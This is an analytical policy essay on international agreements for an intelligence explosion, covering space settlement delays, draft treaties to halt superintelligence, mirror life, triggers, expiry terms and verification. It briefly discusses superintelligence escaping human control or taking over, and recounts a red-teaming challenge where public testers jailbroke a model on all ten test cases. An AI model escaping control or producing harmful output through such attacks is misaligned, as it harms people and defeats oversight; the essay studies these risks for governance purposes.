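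Parrack and Davidson discuss several advantages of being first to industrialise the solar system. The best orbits are scarce. A country that launches more often has more chances to learn from its mistakes and to practise using robots in space. It can also start building with material from the Moon or asteroids instead of launching it from Earth. This last advantage could be the most important, because the leader's growth would no longer depend on its rockets. A rival that later built equally good rockets would still be far behind.

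They also ask whether the US could keep its rivals out of space altogether. It might use the orbiting interceptors planned for Golden Dome, an American missile defence system, to shoot down other countries' rockets. Rivals could respond with jamming, hacking, lasers or attacks on launch sites. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), writing for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, argue that space-based interceptors would be expensive and brittle, and that Russia and China could easily find countermeasures. But they are writing about defence against missiles, and a large cargo rocket is probably an easier target, because its engines burn for longer and everyone knows where its launch site is. Parrack expects the US to build the means to dominate space but hold back from using them.

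### Data centres in orbit

Commercial plans are already increasing the demand for rockets. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' use of radio in the US, gave SpaceX permission to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centres, a project called Starmind. SpaceX must launch the first satellite by November 2033, half of them by November 2038 and all of them by November 2040, according to *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026). Nvidia announced a computing platform for the satellites less than a week after the approval, according to *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026).

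SpaceX may never build most of its planned orbital data centres. It wants to add 100 gigawatts of computing in orbit each year, which it expects to take thousands of launches annually. In *Starmind*, Canales (2026) counts only about 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared, and notes that Starship has reached orbit only twice. In the slower of two scenarios in Forethought's report on data centres, 1,095 launches carry about 4 gigawatts of computing. At that rate, 145 launches would carry about half a gigawatt. Canales expects a pilot fleet at most. He used to work at Viasat, a satellite company that opposed SpaceX's licence, but half a gigawatt is so far below 100 that moderate errors in his estimates wouldn't change his conclusion.

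Even a pilot fleet would matter to an agreement, because it would help pay for the rockets that a country would need to industrialise the solar system. The licence also shows how countries currently make decisions about space. *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation* (David, 2026) quotes the FCC's order, which approved the project because it would advance "American leadership in space and artificial intelligence". No other country had to agree. The licence's deadlines also push SpaceX to launch sooner, whereas an agreement to delay would need licences that reward waiting.

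### Would the leader agree to wait?

In Moorhouse's model, a country with a 99% chance of winning would insist on at least 91% of everything. A US government that felt that far ahead would see little reason to accept limits, though a 99% share of launch capacity is not the same as a 99% chance of winning. To keep an agreement, the government would also have to restrain SpaceX. It legally could, since American companies need a government licence to launch, but it relies on SpaceX for most of its access to space.

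The US might accept limits in return for something it wants. Parrack and Davidson discuss whether American strength in space could compensate if Chinese industry grew faster on Earth. If each country feared the other's strength, the US could agree to put off settling space in return for China limiting how quickly it builds factories and robots. Parrack and Davidson think the American lead in space could affect a bargain even if no space race took place. Each side's demands would depend on what it could do without a deal.

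MacAskill complains that governments don't take large-scale settlement seriously because they think it is very unlikely in the next 10 to 30 years. They therefore see little to lose by accepting limits now, but few officials will spend time on them. Once asteroid mining looks profitable, the limits will get more attention and much more opposition.

A ban on launches would be fairly easy to check, because rockets are bright, hot and loud, and most large ones leave from known sites. Many objects are also tracked once they are in space, and SCSP reports that the number tracked rose from about 25,000 in 2019 to 48,500. It is harder to find out what a satellite is for, or what a robot is doing on the far side of an asteroid.

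Interstellar probes are small enough to hide, but very fast ones need enormous energy. Accelerating a one-kilogram probe to 99% of the speed of light would take about as much energy as the world uses in eight hours. Accelerating it to 1% of the speed of light would take only about the energy released by a thousand tonnes of TNT, which a country might conceal. But the slow probe would take over 400 years to reach even the nearest star, and if other countries discovered it within the first four centuries, they could send a faster one and arrive first. A country therefore could not cheat both quickly and secretly. The main risk is that a country with a large industry far from Earth could launch thousands of fast probes before anyone could stop it.

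### What would be lost by waiting

The universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, so a probe launched today could reach some galaxies that a probe launched next year could not. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calls the region that people could still influence the "affectable universe". It extends about 16.5 billion light years in every direction and contains about 20 billion galaxies, twice the number that MacAskill and Moorhouse use.

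A simple calculation gives the yearly loss. A signal sent a year later has one year less to travel, so the edge of the region moves inwards by about one light year, measured in today's distances. The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, so the share lost each year is about three times the share by which the radius shrinks:

3 × 1 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1 / 5,500,000,000.

| Length of delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Number of galaxies lost |
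|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 in 5.5 billion | 4 |
| 20 years | 1 in 275 million | 70 |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 5.5 million | 3,600 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 5,500 | 3.6 million |

An entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, edited by Pablo and Leo, gives a similar figure using a rougher method. The universe is about 10 billion years old, so we shouldn't expect natural processes to destroy much more than one part in 10 billion of its value each year.

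"Astronomical waste" is Nick Bostrom's term for the value lost when people delay using the universe's resources. Each year of delay loses four galaxies, which contain hundreds of billions of stars. That is an enormous loss in absolute terms but tiny compared with what remains, since losing 1% of the galaxies would take about 55 million years. Someone who cared only about the total value of the future should accept a 20-year delay if it raised the chance of a good outcome by more than about one in 275 million.

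People alive today have more to lose from a delay. A 60-year-old might not live to the end of a 20-year delay, and so would miss the benefits of a vast space economy. How much this matters depends on what space can provide that Earth can't, which seems to be very little in the near term. Forethought's report on data centres estimates that building a gigawatt of computing and running it for five years would cost $36.8 billion on Earth with on-site solar and gas power. In orbit it would cost $35 billion if launch costs fell to $100 per kilogram, and $30.3 billion if they fell to $50. Launches cost about $1,500 per kilogram at the time of the report. Canales reviewed four independent models and found that computing in orbit costs from 1.5 to more than 3 times as much as on Earth.

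The economic case for expansion would be much stronger after an industrial explosion, when factories on Earth might run short of energy or overheat the planet. Expansion under a generous cap would meet most of that need. Even the cap in the example above, which limits the world to one Earth's worth of sunlight from space, would leave room for everyone to become far richer than today's richest people.

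### Safety from disasters

Some people want to settle space quickly so that a single disaster can't kill everyone. *Riding Gravity Away from Doomsday* (2015) makes an extreme version of this argument. It considers a catastrophe that could begin anywhere, with a fixed probability each year, and spread through space at close to the speed of light. Such a catastrophe would eventually reach ordinary colonies. But if people settled galaxies far enough apart, the expansion of the universe would eventually stop even light from travelling between them. After that, a single catastrophe could not destroy them all. The paper therefore recommends spreading out as fast as possible.

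This is a good reason to settle other galaxies eventually, but a weak reason to start 20 years sooner. The distances between the settlements would take around 10 billion years to double. Even if the chance of such a catastrophe were as high as one in a billion each year, waiting 20 years would add a risk of only about one in 50 million. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are more likely, but Ord has elsewhere put the total risk of human extinction from natural causes at about one in 10,000 per century, or one in 50,000 over 20 years.

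Human-made disasters are a much better argument for hurrying. An engineered disease or a war fought with new weapons might be most likely during the intelligence explosion, when the agreement would be in force. Suppose there were a 1% chance each year of a disaster that killed everyone on Earth but would spare a settlement on Mars. Over a 20-year delay, the chance of losing everyone would be about 18%, which is far too great a risk to take for a fairer division of the asteroids. But the settlement would have to survive without supplies from Earth, and nobody knows how soon one could. It would also give little protection against hostile superintelligence, which could follow people to Mars.

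Countries could reduce this drawback by exempting small refuges from the agreement. A settlement of a few thousand people would use a negligible share of the solar system's resources. The exemption would need strict limits on self-copying factories, since a country could otherwise use its refuge to start the expansion it had promised to delay.

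## Could superintelligence and new weapons be held back by agreement?

Governments would give up almost nothing by promising to delay settling other stars, because nobody is about to do it. But several companies are already trying to build superintelligence, and a promise to stop would cost them money immediately. Governments therefore need to be selective about which technologies they agree not to build.

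### Which technologies belong on the list?

An agreement to hold back a technology makes most sense when four conditions are met. First, the technology could do permanent harm. Second, it could harm people in countries that had no part in building it. Third, whoever built it first would benefit, so rivals might rush to build it even if they would all prefer that nobody did. Fourth, other countries could tell if someone was developing it, since otherwise only the honest ones would hold back.

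A large reward for being first makes an agreement more useful, because countries may hold back without a treaty when nobody gains much by building a technology. It also makes the agreement harder to keep, because it gives every country a reason to cheat.

The table below applies these conditions to four technologies. Engineered pathogens are germs altered to spread more easily or kill more people. Mirror life would consist of organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life. Automated militaries would use AI and robots in place of most soldiers.

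| Technology | Permanent harm? | Harm to other countries? | Reward for being first? | Visible to others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Yes, if people lose control of it | Yes | Very large, if the builder keeps control | Large data centres are, but new ideas aren't |
| Engineered pathogens | Yes, and the germ might never die out | Yes | Small, unless the attacker has a vaccine | Hardly |
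| Mirror life | Possibly, to people and ecosystems | Yes | Small | Hardly |
| Automated militaries | Mainly if they keep someone in power indefinitely | Yes, especially rivals | Large | Factories are, but software isn't |

Superintelligence is the strongest candidate for the list, but it is also the hardest to hold back because the potential gains are so large. Engineered pathogens are another strong candidate, and the Biological Weapons Convention already bans their use as weapons. The ban is hard to enforce because a small team could make one in an ordinary laboratory. Governments might do better to control what the team has to buy, such as made-to-order DNA, than to search for the team.

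Automated militaries are the weakest candidate for a complete ban. A government can undo the decision to build one by scrapping its robots, and it may have good reasons to want them for defence. A ban would also be hard to check, because a software update might turn a civilian drone into a weapon. A narrower promise that no leader may command an automated army alone could address the most lasting danger, permanent dictatorship.

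### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt that might last decades.

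The US and China would form the coalition's executive council, and each could veto any decision. A technical body would set detailed rules and coordinate inspections. Other countries could join the coalition, but would get a vote on the council only if the existing members admitted them. Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to join eventually. They estimate that if the US stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the US and China stopped, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

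The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the treaty limits training computation instead, measured in FLOP, the basic arithmetic operations that chips perform. Its hardware limits use Nvidia's H100 chip as a unit.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
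| Training with up to 10²² operations | Anyone may do it without approval |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it beforehand, on site, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, unless the technical body makes an exception |
| Further training of a model that already existed | Banned above 10²³ operations |
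| Owning a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | The chips must be in a declared, monitored facility within 120 days |

These limits are strict. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times the maximum to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded the maximum. But the rules would affect few hobbyists, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. With that many chips, a developer would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

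Limits on computation would not work for long if researchers kept finding better algorithms. If these keep cutting the computation needed for training by two thirds a year, a model that takes two years to train on 16 H100s today will take nine days in four years. Anyone could then train it on hardware that the treaty does not restrict.

The draft therefore also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. The technical body would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Countries could not fund, teach or publish the banned research. Scher and colleagues think the restrictions are enforceable because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, and perhaps a few hundred of them are essential.

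People could keep using existing AI models, including those behind ChatGPT. They could also develop AI for particular jobs, such as diagnosing diseases, discovering drugs or driving cars, and the technical body could exempt some of these projects from the computation limits. Companies would still own their data centres.

Members would get the right to own large groups of AI chips and to buy more from one another, along with some assurance that their rivals were not secretly building superintelligence. But none of the draft treaty's fifteen articles covers how to divide the gains if someone builds superintelligence after the halt. A country that expected to be behind at that point would have the same fear of losing as before, so the treaty would work better alongside a sharing agreement.

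Countries that refused to join the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. If there were credible evidence that a country was trying to build superintelligence, members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the country's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. They would have to explain publicly what they were attacking and when they would stop, and they could not annex territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate. A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large groups of chips.

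Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would end the American lead in AI and create powers that governments could abuse. But they think a race would threaten political freedom more than the treaty would, because it might leave ten or fewer people in control of superintelligence. They acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to sign, and suggest smaller steps first. For example, the US and China could promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals.

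Part of the draft is already out of date. It places few restrictions on existing models because, in August 2025, it was not clear that they could help much with building superintelligence. AI has improved a great deal since then. A treaty signed today would probably also have to restrict how people use existing models, which is harder to check than training.

### Restricting AI only if it proves dangerous

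A milder proposal would let development continue unless official testers found it too dangerous. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, call this a conditional AI safety treaty. Like MIRI's draft, it would need both the US and China, and would ideally cover military AI. But exceeding its computation threshold would lead to an inspection rather than a ban.

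AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would choose the threshold. Thresholds in the other proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold difference. The institutes would test each model above the threshold several times during its development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management. If an institute found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make the developer pause.

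This treaty should be easier to sign because it places little burden on developers unless their models fail. Neither the US nor China knows whose model would fail first, and that uncertainty also favours early agreement. But a model might fail when its developer had spent billions and was close to winning, and the developer's government would then have a strong reason to dispute the result.

The proposal depends heavily on the quality of the tests, and Scholefield and colleagues note that the UK's institute has said its tests cannot certify that a model is safe. The proposal is also unclear about what happens when results are inconclusive. Developers would have to convince the institutes that a model's risk was acceptable, but governments would have to order a pause only if the institutes decided the risk was unacceptable. With tests this unreliable, many models could meet neither condition.

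Some researchers expect each country's testing institute to get full access only to models from its own companies, in which case China would have to trust an American institute's judgement of an American model. MIRI's draft avoids this problem by requiring inspectors from both countries to approve large training runs, though either country could then block the other's projects for selfish reasons.

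Scholefield and colleagues are probably right that governments would accept their treaty more readily. Whether it would be enough depends on whether testers could recognise a dangerous model in time to stop it. Scher and colleagues doubt this, so they prefer to halt development well before models become dangerous.

### Mirror life

Biologists are already trying to stop one technology, mirror bacteria, before it exists. Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life uses right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems, many antibiotics and the viruses that normally kill bacteria might not work against it. BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) describes how it could spread through people, crops and wildlife with little to stop it. Most food would have the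 wrong handedness for it, but some bacteria live on simple chemicals, such as carbon dioxide, that have no handedness.

In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave Yale and the University of California, San Diego, nearly $4 million for projects that aimed to build mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

In December 2024, 38 scientists, by the count in CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, warned of the danger of mirror life. They recommended that researchers stop trying to create it until there was "compelling evidence" that it would be harmless, Chemistry World reported. Some of them had worked towards mirror life themselves and had given it up, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

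Several meetings followed, including ones at the Institut Pasteur in France and the University of Manchester. At the end of 2025, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, through which some of the scientists organise this work, warned that other biological research might accidentally make mirror life easier to create. The UN's scientific advisory board agreed in March 2026 that the ability to create mirror life was growing. In July 2026, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) urged the US to work with China on collective restraint.

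Restraint on mirror life is so far voluntary. BBC Science Focus reported in July 2026 that no group was known to be trying to create a mirror organism, but a global moratorium was still only proposed. Experts disagree about where to draw the line. Many regard a mirror ribosome, the structure that would build a mirror cell's proteins, as an important step towards mirror life. Some want to ban it, and others think it would be useful for making drugs. Sebastian Oehm, whose company studies mirror proteins, wants a line well short of a living cell. He argues that "you don't want to draw the line just before the final bad outcome", because even a small violation could then put the world at risk.

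David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, doubts that mirror bacteria would be so dangerous. He points out that some mirror molecules have provoked strong immune responses in animals, and that several common antibiotics don't depend on handedness. He may be right, but the most direct way to find out would be to create a mirror bacterium. Scientists can instead learn a good deal by testing mirror molecules, which are much safer because they can't reproduce.

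Mirror life is a much easier case than superintelligence. Experts estimate that it is 10 to 30 years away, no large industry depends on it, and a country that created it first would gain little. Even so, there was no moratorium 19 months after the warning. The scientists' success in changing one another's minds is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that companies would give up a technology that might make them extremely rich.

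### What would the world give up?

One objection to these bans is that they would delay valuable medicines and economic growth. With mirror life, the loss seems small. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* explains that companies could use mirror bacteria to produce large quantities of mirror drugs, which may last longer in the body. But chemists can already make some mirror molecules without living cells. Oehm finds this debate easier than most because the useful molecules are separate from the dangerous bacteria.

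Superintelligence is harder to hold back by agreement because the same system might both cure diseases and escape human control. Scher and colleagues argue that medical research could continue with existing and specialised AI. This would preserve some of the benefits, but possibly not the largest ones.

A rough calculation shows how much the length of a halt matters. Suppose a halt removed a 10% chance of extinction, which would save 800 million of the 8 billion people alive today on average. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent all of these deaths, a halt of more than about 13 years would lead to more deaths than it prevented. If superintelligence could prevent a quarter of them, the limit would be about 53 years. Both limits would be halved if the halt removed only half of the risk. These figures leave out future generations, who would never exist if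 humanity died out. Counting them would justify a far longer halt.

### Small laboratories, defence and cheating

Bans are also hard to enforce on research that needs little equipment. MIRI's draft relies on frontier AI needing thousands of expensive chips, but a few people with ordinary computers might discover a completely different way to build AI. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would not withstand such a discovery. They propose interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers, which would probably deter most people but might miss a small, determined group.

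Biologists have a similar problem, and one answer is to restrict supplies. Governments could let DNA companies sell short pieces of mirror DNA but ban sales of anything close to a whole genome. This would work only if every major supplier followed the rule and nobody could easily make long pieces at home.

Some people would rather build defences than ban a technology, but Scher and colleagues argue that some weapons may be too cheap to use and too difficult to defend against, and that attackers may get powerful AI before defenders have fixed every weakness. Defensive research can also continue under a ban if it doesn't require building the banned technology. For example, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, offers grants for research into which antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, without creating the bacteria. This second argument is much weaker for automated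 militaries, because drones that defend a border could also attack across it.

The most serious objection is that a ban rewards whoever breaks it. For mirror life, Kalra and colleagues recommend that the US promise never to create it, even if it suspects others are trying. This makes sense because a second mirror organism would give no protection against the first. But a country that held back from building superintelligence while its rival cheated might lose everything.

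MIRI's draft is meant to make cheating slow and visible by gathering chips in monitored places, where other countries could also disable them. But sudden inspections of suspicious sites need the consent of the whole executive council, so the US and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory. Each could still spy on the other and treat a veto as a warning. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent for using force. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and an attack on American or Chinese data centres could start a nuclear war.

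Destroying the world's AI chips and chip factories would give honest countries more warning, since a country that cheated might then need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI. Countries would therefore give up less by joining their treaty, but a country that broke it could move much faster.

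## When would an agreement take effect, and how would it end?

Governments that agreed on what to share and which irreversible actions to avoid would still have to decide when their commitments took effect. If they negotiate early, few leaders will think the subject deserves their time, but if they wait until the need is obvious, one country may be too strong to have reason to bargain, and there will probably be less surplus to divide.

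Leaders have become more interested. Fear of catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for the September 2026 meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries then agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents. But two days later, Olson (2026) reported in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that some of the field's pioneers had warned that time may be short.

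Parties can sign early but have the promise take effect later, at a trigger, meaning an agreed event or measurement. In the windfall clause, the trigger is a company's profits.

### A convention at the threshold

William MacAskill's *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* (Forethought, January 2026) suggests using a trigger to decide when countries should negotiate. He describes it as work in progress that he doesn't plan to take further.

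Experts would first choose benchmarks to show when an intelligence explosion was beginning. These could include tests of AI systems, investment in AI and economic statistics. A panel of leading experts would use these only as a guide when deciding whether AI had crossed the threshold. The US would promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month once the panel decided that it had, and to hold a convention during that month. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did nothing aggressive, such as stealing American models.

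The delegates would draft treaties on subjects that have few rules. MacAskill's list includes limits on AI development, new weapons, claims in space, the rights of digital beings, and how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. It also includes resources on Earth that could suddenly become valuable, such as the ocean surface, which could hold solar panels.

The threshold has to fall within a fairly narrow period. MacAskill wants it to come before there is a serious risk of AI takeover and while weaker countries can still pressure the leader, for example by refusing to supply essential equipment. But he wants it late enough that politicians can see an intelligence explosion coming and AI can help the delegates think.

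The plan's main attraction is that it creates a deadline. AI progress speeds up gradually, so on any given day politicians can put the problem off. A planned convention would also give researchers a reason to prepare drafts beforehand, much as people do most of the work on a constitution before the convention meets. The delegates could extend the pause if they needed more time.

But a sharing agreement reached so late will be worth less as insurance. MacAskill thinks the strongest alternative is to write substantive rules now. He prefers the convention because delegates would have better information and AI advice, and because more people would take the danger seriously.

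### Would the pause work?

The US might see no reason to pause while it was winning. MacAskill replies that pausing would make other countries less likely to steal US models, interrupt the US supply chain or attack first. He also expects political leaders to be nervous about an upheaval that could remove them from power.

A pause is riskier if the lead is small. MacAskill thinks the leader will probably be more than a month ahead, but concedes that the plan might fail if the lead is only a few months. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If China kept working during a one-month pause, the US would still be six months ahead, provided nobody stole its models. The US could not extend the pause many times without losing its lead unless China had stopped too.

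A very fast intelligence explosion could be over before the delegates arrived. MacAskill thinks it is very unlikely to take only days or weeks, and expects it to take between several months and a few years. Countries could also agree to start the pause automatically when the panel declared the threshold crossed, so that no time would be lost to travel and preparation.

American control of the text is a more serious weakness. Other countries would provide "input", but MacAskill expects the US would probably make the final decisions. He compares this to the founding of the United Nations, whose charter the US wrote almost entirely. He is open to giving other countries more power but thinks the US would be much less likely to agree to that. China would have to stop its own work in return for a chance to give advice that the US could ignore. MacAskill expects countries that are behind to gain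 more by attending than by stealing models, but that depends on what the US offers them.

The panel could also be wrong. A reader who commented on the proposal worried that the panel might declare an intelligence explosion because AI had passed some benchmark, even though progress was not exploding. The reader also imagined dangers from gradual progress building up while everyone waited for an explosion that never came. MacAskill's closest reply is that calling a convention has no significant downside if progress turns out to be slow. This seems too optimistic, because governments that had stopped work for a false alarm would be less likely to stop for a real one. Still, a late declaration would be much worse than an early one, so the panel should accept some risk of a false alarm.

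### Has AI already crossed the threshold?

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI did 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* In September, OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. The pioneers' warning came from a paper by 22 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist. They think that within two years AI could do most complex AI research projects that take people months, according to Jeong (2026) in iNews24's *The age of AI developing AI*.

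These figures don't show that an explosion has begun. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do 90% of the work for research to go ten times as fast. This simple calculation ignores any help AI gives people with their share, but it suggests that most of the acceleration is still to come.

However, MacAskill's threshold is supposed to fall before that acceleration. AI in late 2026 probably meets a reasonable version of the threshold, because an intelligence explosion is now close enough for presidents to discuss, AI can do days of research for the delegates, and the US still depends on other countries for chips. A panel could well disagree with that judgement, especially if it wanted to see unusual economic growth first. Naam (2026) makes the sceptical case about self-improving AI in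 *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*.

A panel's verdict would have no effect today, because the US has not promised to pause. Governments that want to use a trigger have to agree on it before AI reaches it, and AI may already have reached this one.

### Writing terms that can change

In GovAI's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, Cullen O'Keefe looks to contract law for ways to write agreements about an unpredictable future. His main conclusion is that the parties may need to agree now to be bound by some decisions that they or others make later.

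The simplest tool is an option, an offer that one side can't withdraw for an agreed period. For example, the US could give China the right to buy a set amount of computing power at a fixed price at any time in the next ten years. China could then wait to see whether it needed the computing power.

A contract can also set a general standard, such as "best efforts", instead of listing every duty. American courts enforce such a standard only if they have something to measure performance against. One court upheld a promise to market books with "due professional skill and competence", because publishing has familiar norms. Another refused to enforce an author and publisher's promise to use their best efforts to agree on a renewal. There are no norms for dividing the gains from superintelligence, so a promise of "a fair share" would have to be defined much more exactly.

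Parties can agree to renegotiate if specified events occur. A 1994 model oil contract from Qatar required new talks to restore the original balance of the deal if a change in the law affected the contractor's finances. O'Keefe warns that renegotiation can fail when one side's bargaining power has jumped, which superintelligence might cause. He suggests a default that favours the weaker side if the talks break down, such as a large payment by the stronger side.

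Neutral outsiders can settle disputes that the parties can't. MacAskill's panel, for example, would decide when the threshold had been crossed. O'Keefe notes that it is usually unwise to name a particular expert years ahead, because that person might die, retire or develop a conflict of interest. The parties can instead name an organisation to choose the experts when the time comes. Conflicts of interest matter here because many leading AI experts work for the companies that would have to pause.

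The law already excuses some broken promises when circumstances change. A shipowner may refuse to sail to a port if a civil war breaks out and rebels threaten to sink ships going there. But if war closes the Suez Canal and adds 3,000 miles to the voyage, the shipowner must still deliver. Treaty law has a similar but very narrow rule, which applies only if the parties did not foresee the change. A legal scholar whom O'Keefe quotes says no country has ever used it successfully in court. A country that won the AI race might still argue that superintelligence had changed everything. The agreement could weaken that argument by stating that its members expected AI to transform the world and meant their promises to remain binding afterward.

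Laws and treaties can also expire unless renewed. In his 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill recommends this for any major new law or institution, especially on questions nobody is yet wise enough to settle, such as what rights to give AI. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". MacAskill adds that the period could be an amount of computation instead of a number of years. If technology began to advance ten times as fast, a 20-year treaty would span 200 years' worth of change at the old pace. A treaty that expired after a set amount of computation would come up for renewal much sooner.

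### Intelsat and Antarctica

Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, began with temporary rules. Under the interim agreements of 1964, the US had 60.1% of the votes and an American company, COMSAT, managed the system. The US share could never fall below 50.5%, but the most important decisions needed another 12.5% of the votes, so the US had to persuade some of its allies. The other members accepted American control in return for a promise of new negotiations. Talks began in February 1969, and the permanent agreements took effect four years later. They capped the American share at 40% and transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat.

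Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the US accepted this because it wanted a quick success in the space race and control over early decisions, such as which kind of satellite to use. Everyone also expected the US technological lead to shrink, which would give the Europeans a stronger bargaining position later. MacAskill and Rose Hadshar recommend a similar interim arrangement for the first AGI project in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*.

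The opposite could be true with AI. If the US lead grew, other countries would be weaker when they returned to negotiate, so they should want to settle the permanent terms first. An entire intelligence explosion could also happen in less than the four years of talks.

*The Antarctic Treaty* (1961) imposes restrictions that continue unless countries agree to change them. Twelve countries signed it in 1959, including the US and the Soviet Union. Several of them already claimed parts of Antarctica, and the treaty let them keep those claims but banned enlarging them or making new ones. Nothing a country does there while the treaty is in force can support a claim. An agreement to delay settling space would need similar terms.

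The Antarctic Treaty has no expiry date. In June 1991, thirty years after it took effect, any country with a vote at its regular meetings gained the right to call a review conference. A majority at the conference could approve an amendment, but it would take effect only after every voting country had ratified it. If that didn't happen within two years, any member could give notice and leave two years later. Leaving this way would therefore take at least four years.

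No country called a conference to review the Antarctic Treaty, and in October 1991 its members agreed to ban mining. The foreword to Frank Klotz's book on American policy in Antarctica had warned of "major revision in 1991 and possibly even elimination". The slow exit process may have helped, but Antarctica was also an easy case because mining there was not yet profitable. A review of space claims after 30 years might come just as the asteroids had become extremely valuable.

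### Why an expiry date can restart a race

A fixed expiry date is simple and easy to check, but it tells everyone when the race could resume. Finke points out that developers who expect a limit on AI to lapse will spend the remaining time getting ready. Suppose a five-year treaty capped the computation used for training, while better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by two thirds each year. By the end, a developer could do with one chip what had taken 243 at the start. A developer that had also stockpiled chips could make a very large leap in its first training run after the treaty ended. Its rivals would know this and have to prepare too.

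Finke therefore imagines raising the limit in steps and compares several conditions for doing so. In the table, "accuracy" means how well a condition reflects whether AI has become safe enough to develop further, and "sovereignty" means how much freedom a country keeps to change its mind.

| Condition for relaxing or leaving the agreement | Accuracy | Ease of checking | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
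| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be decided later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

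These ratings are Finke's own judgement. Progress in safety scores best on accuracy, which Finke considers the most important quality, but it is hard to turn into a test. For example, one group of researchers paid people to try to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days, so a treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too soon.

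MIRI's draft treaty would stay in force until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest this might require, among other things, a research field with years of success at solving alignment problems. Finke instead recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. If members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A member could also withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. The right to withdraw is meant to let members respond if a country outside the agreement starts catching up.

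This plan's weakness is that the limits lapse if members can't agree. A country that wanted to race could reject every proposed condition and wait for the limits to lapse. Under the Antarctic Treaty's rule, the same country would remain bound until it had completed the slow process of leaving. But a government that feared being trapped might refuse to sign an agreement like that.

Expiry dates suit promises to refrain better than promises to share. When a ban on claiming asteroids expires, countries can still decide to renew it. If a promise to share expires after one country has won, the loser has nothing left to offer in return for a renewal. A sharing agreement could let its members revise the details, such as whether to pay in money or computing power, but it would need to prevent any later vote that the winner could control from reducing the loser's minimum share.

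## How could each party check that the others comply?

Few governments would sign an agreement if they couldn't verify that the other parties were keeping it. How hard verification is depends on what the parties have promised.

### Which promises are easiest to check?

The table ranks four kinds of promise from the most visible to the least.

| What needs checking | How visible it is | Why |
|---|---|---|
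| Handing over benefits | Very | The recipient knows whether the money, shares or chips have arrived |
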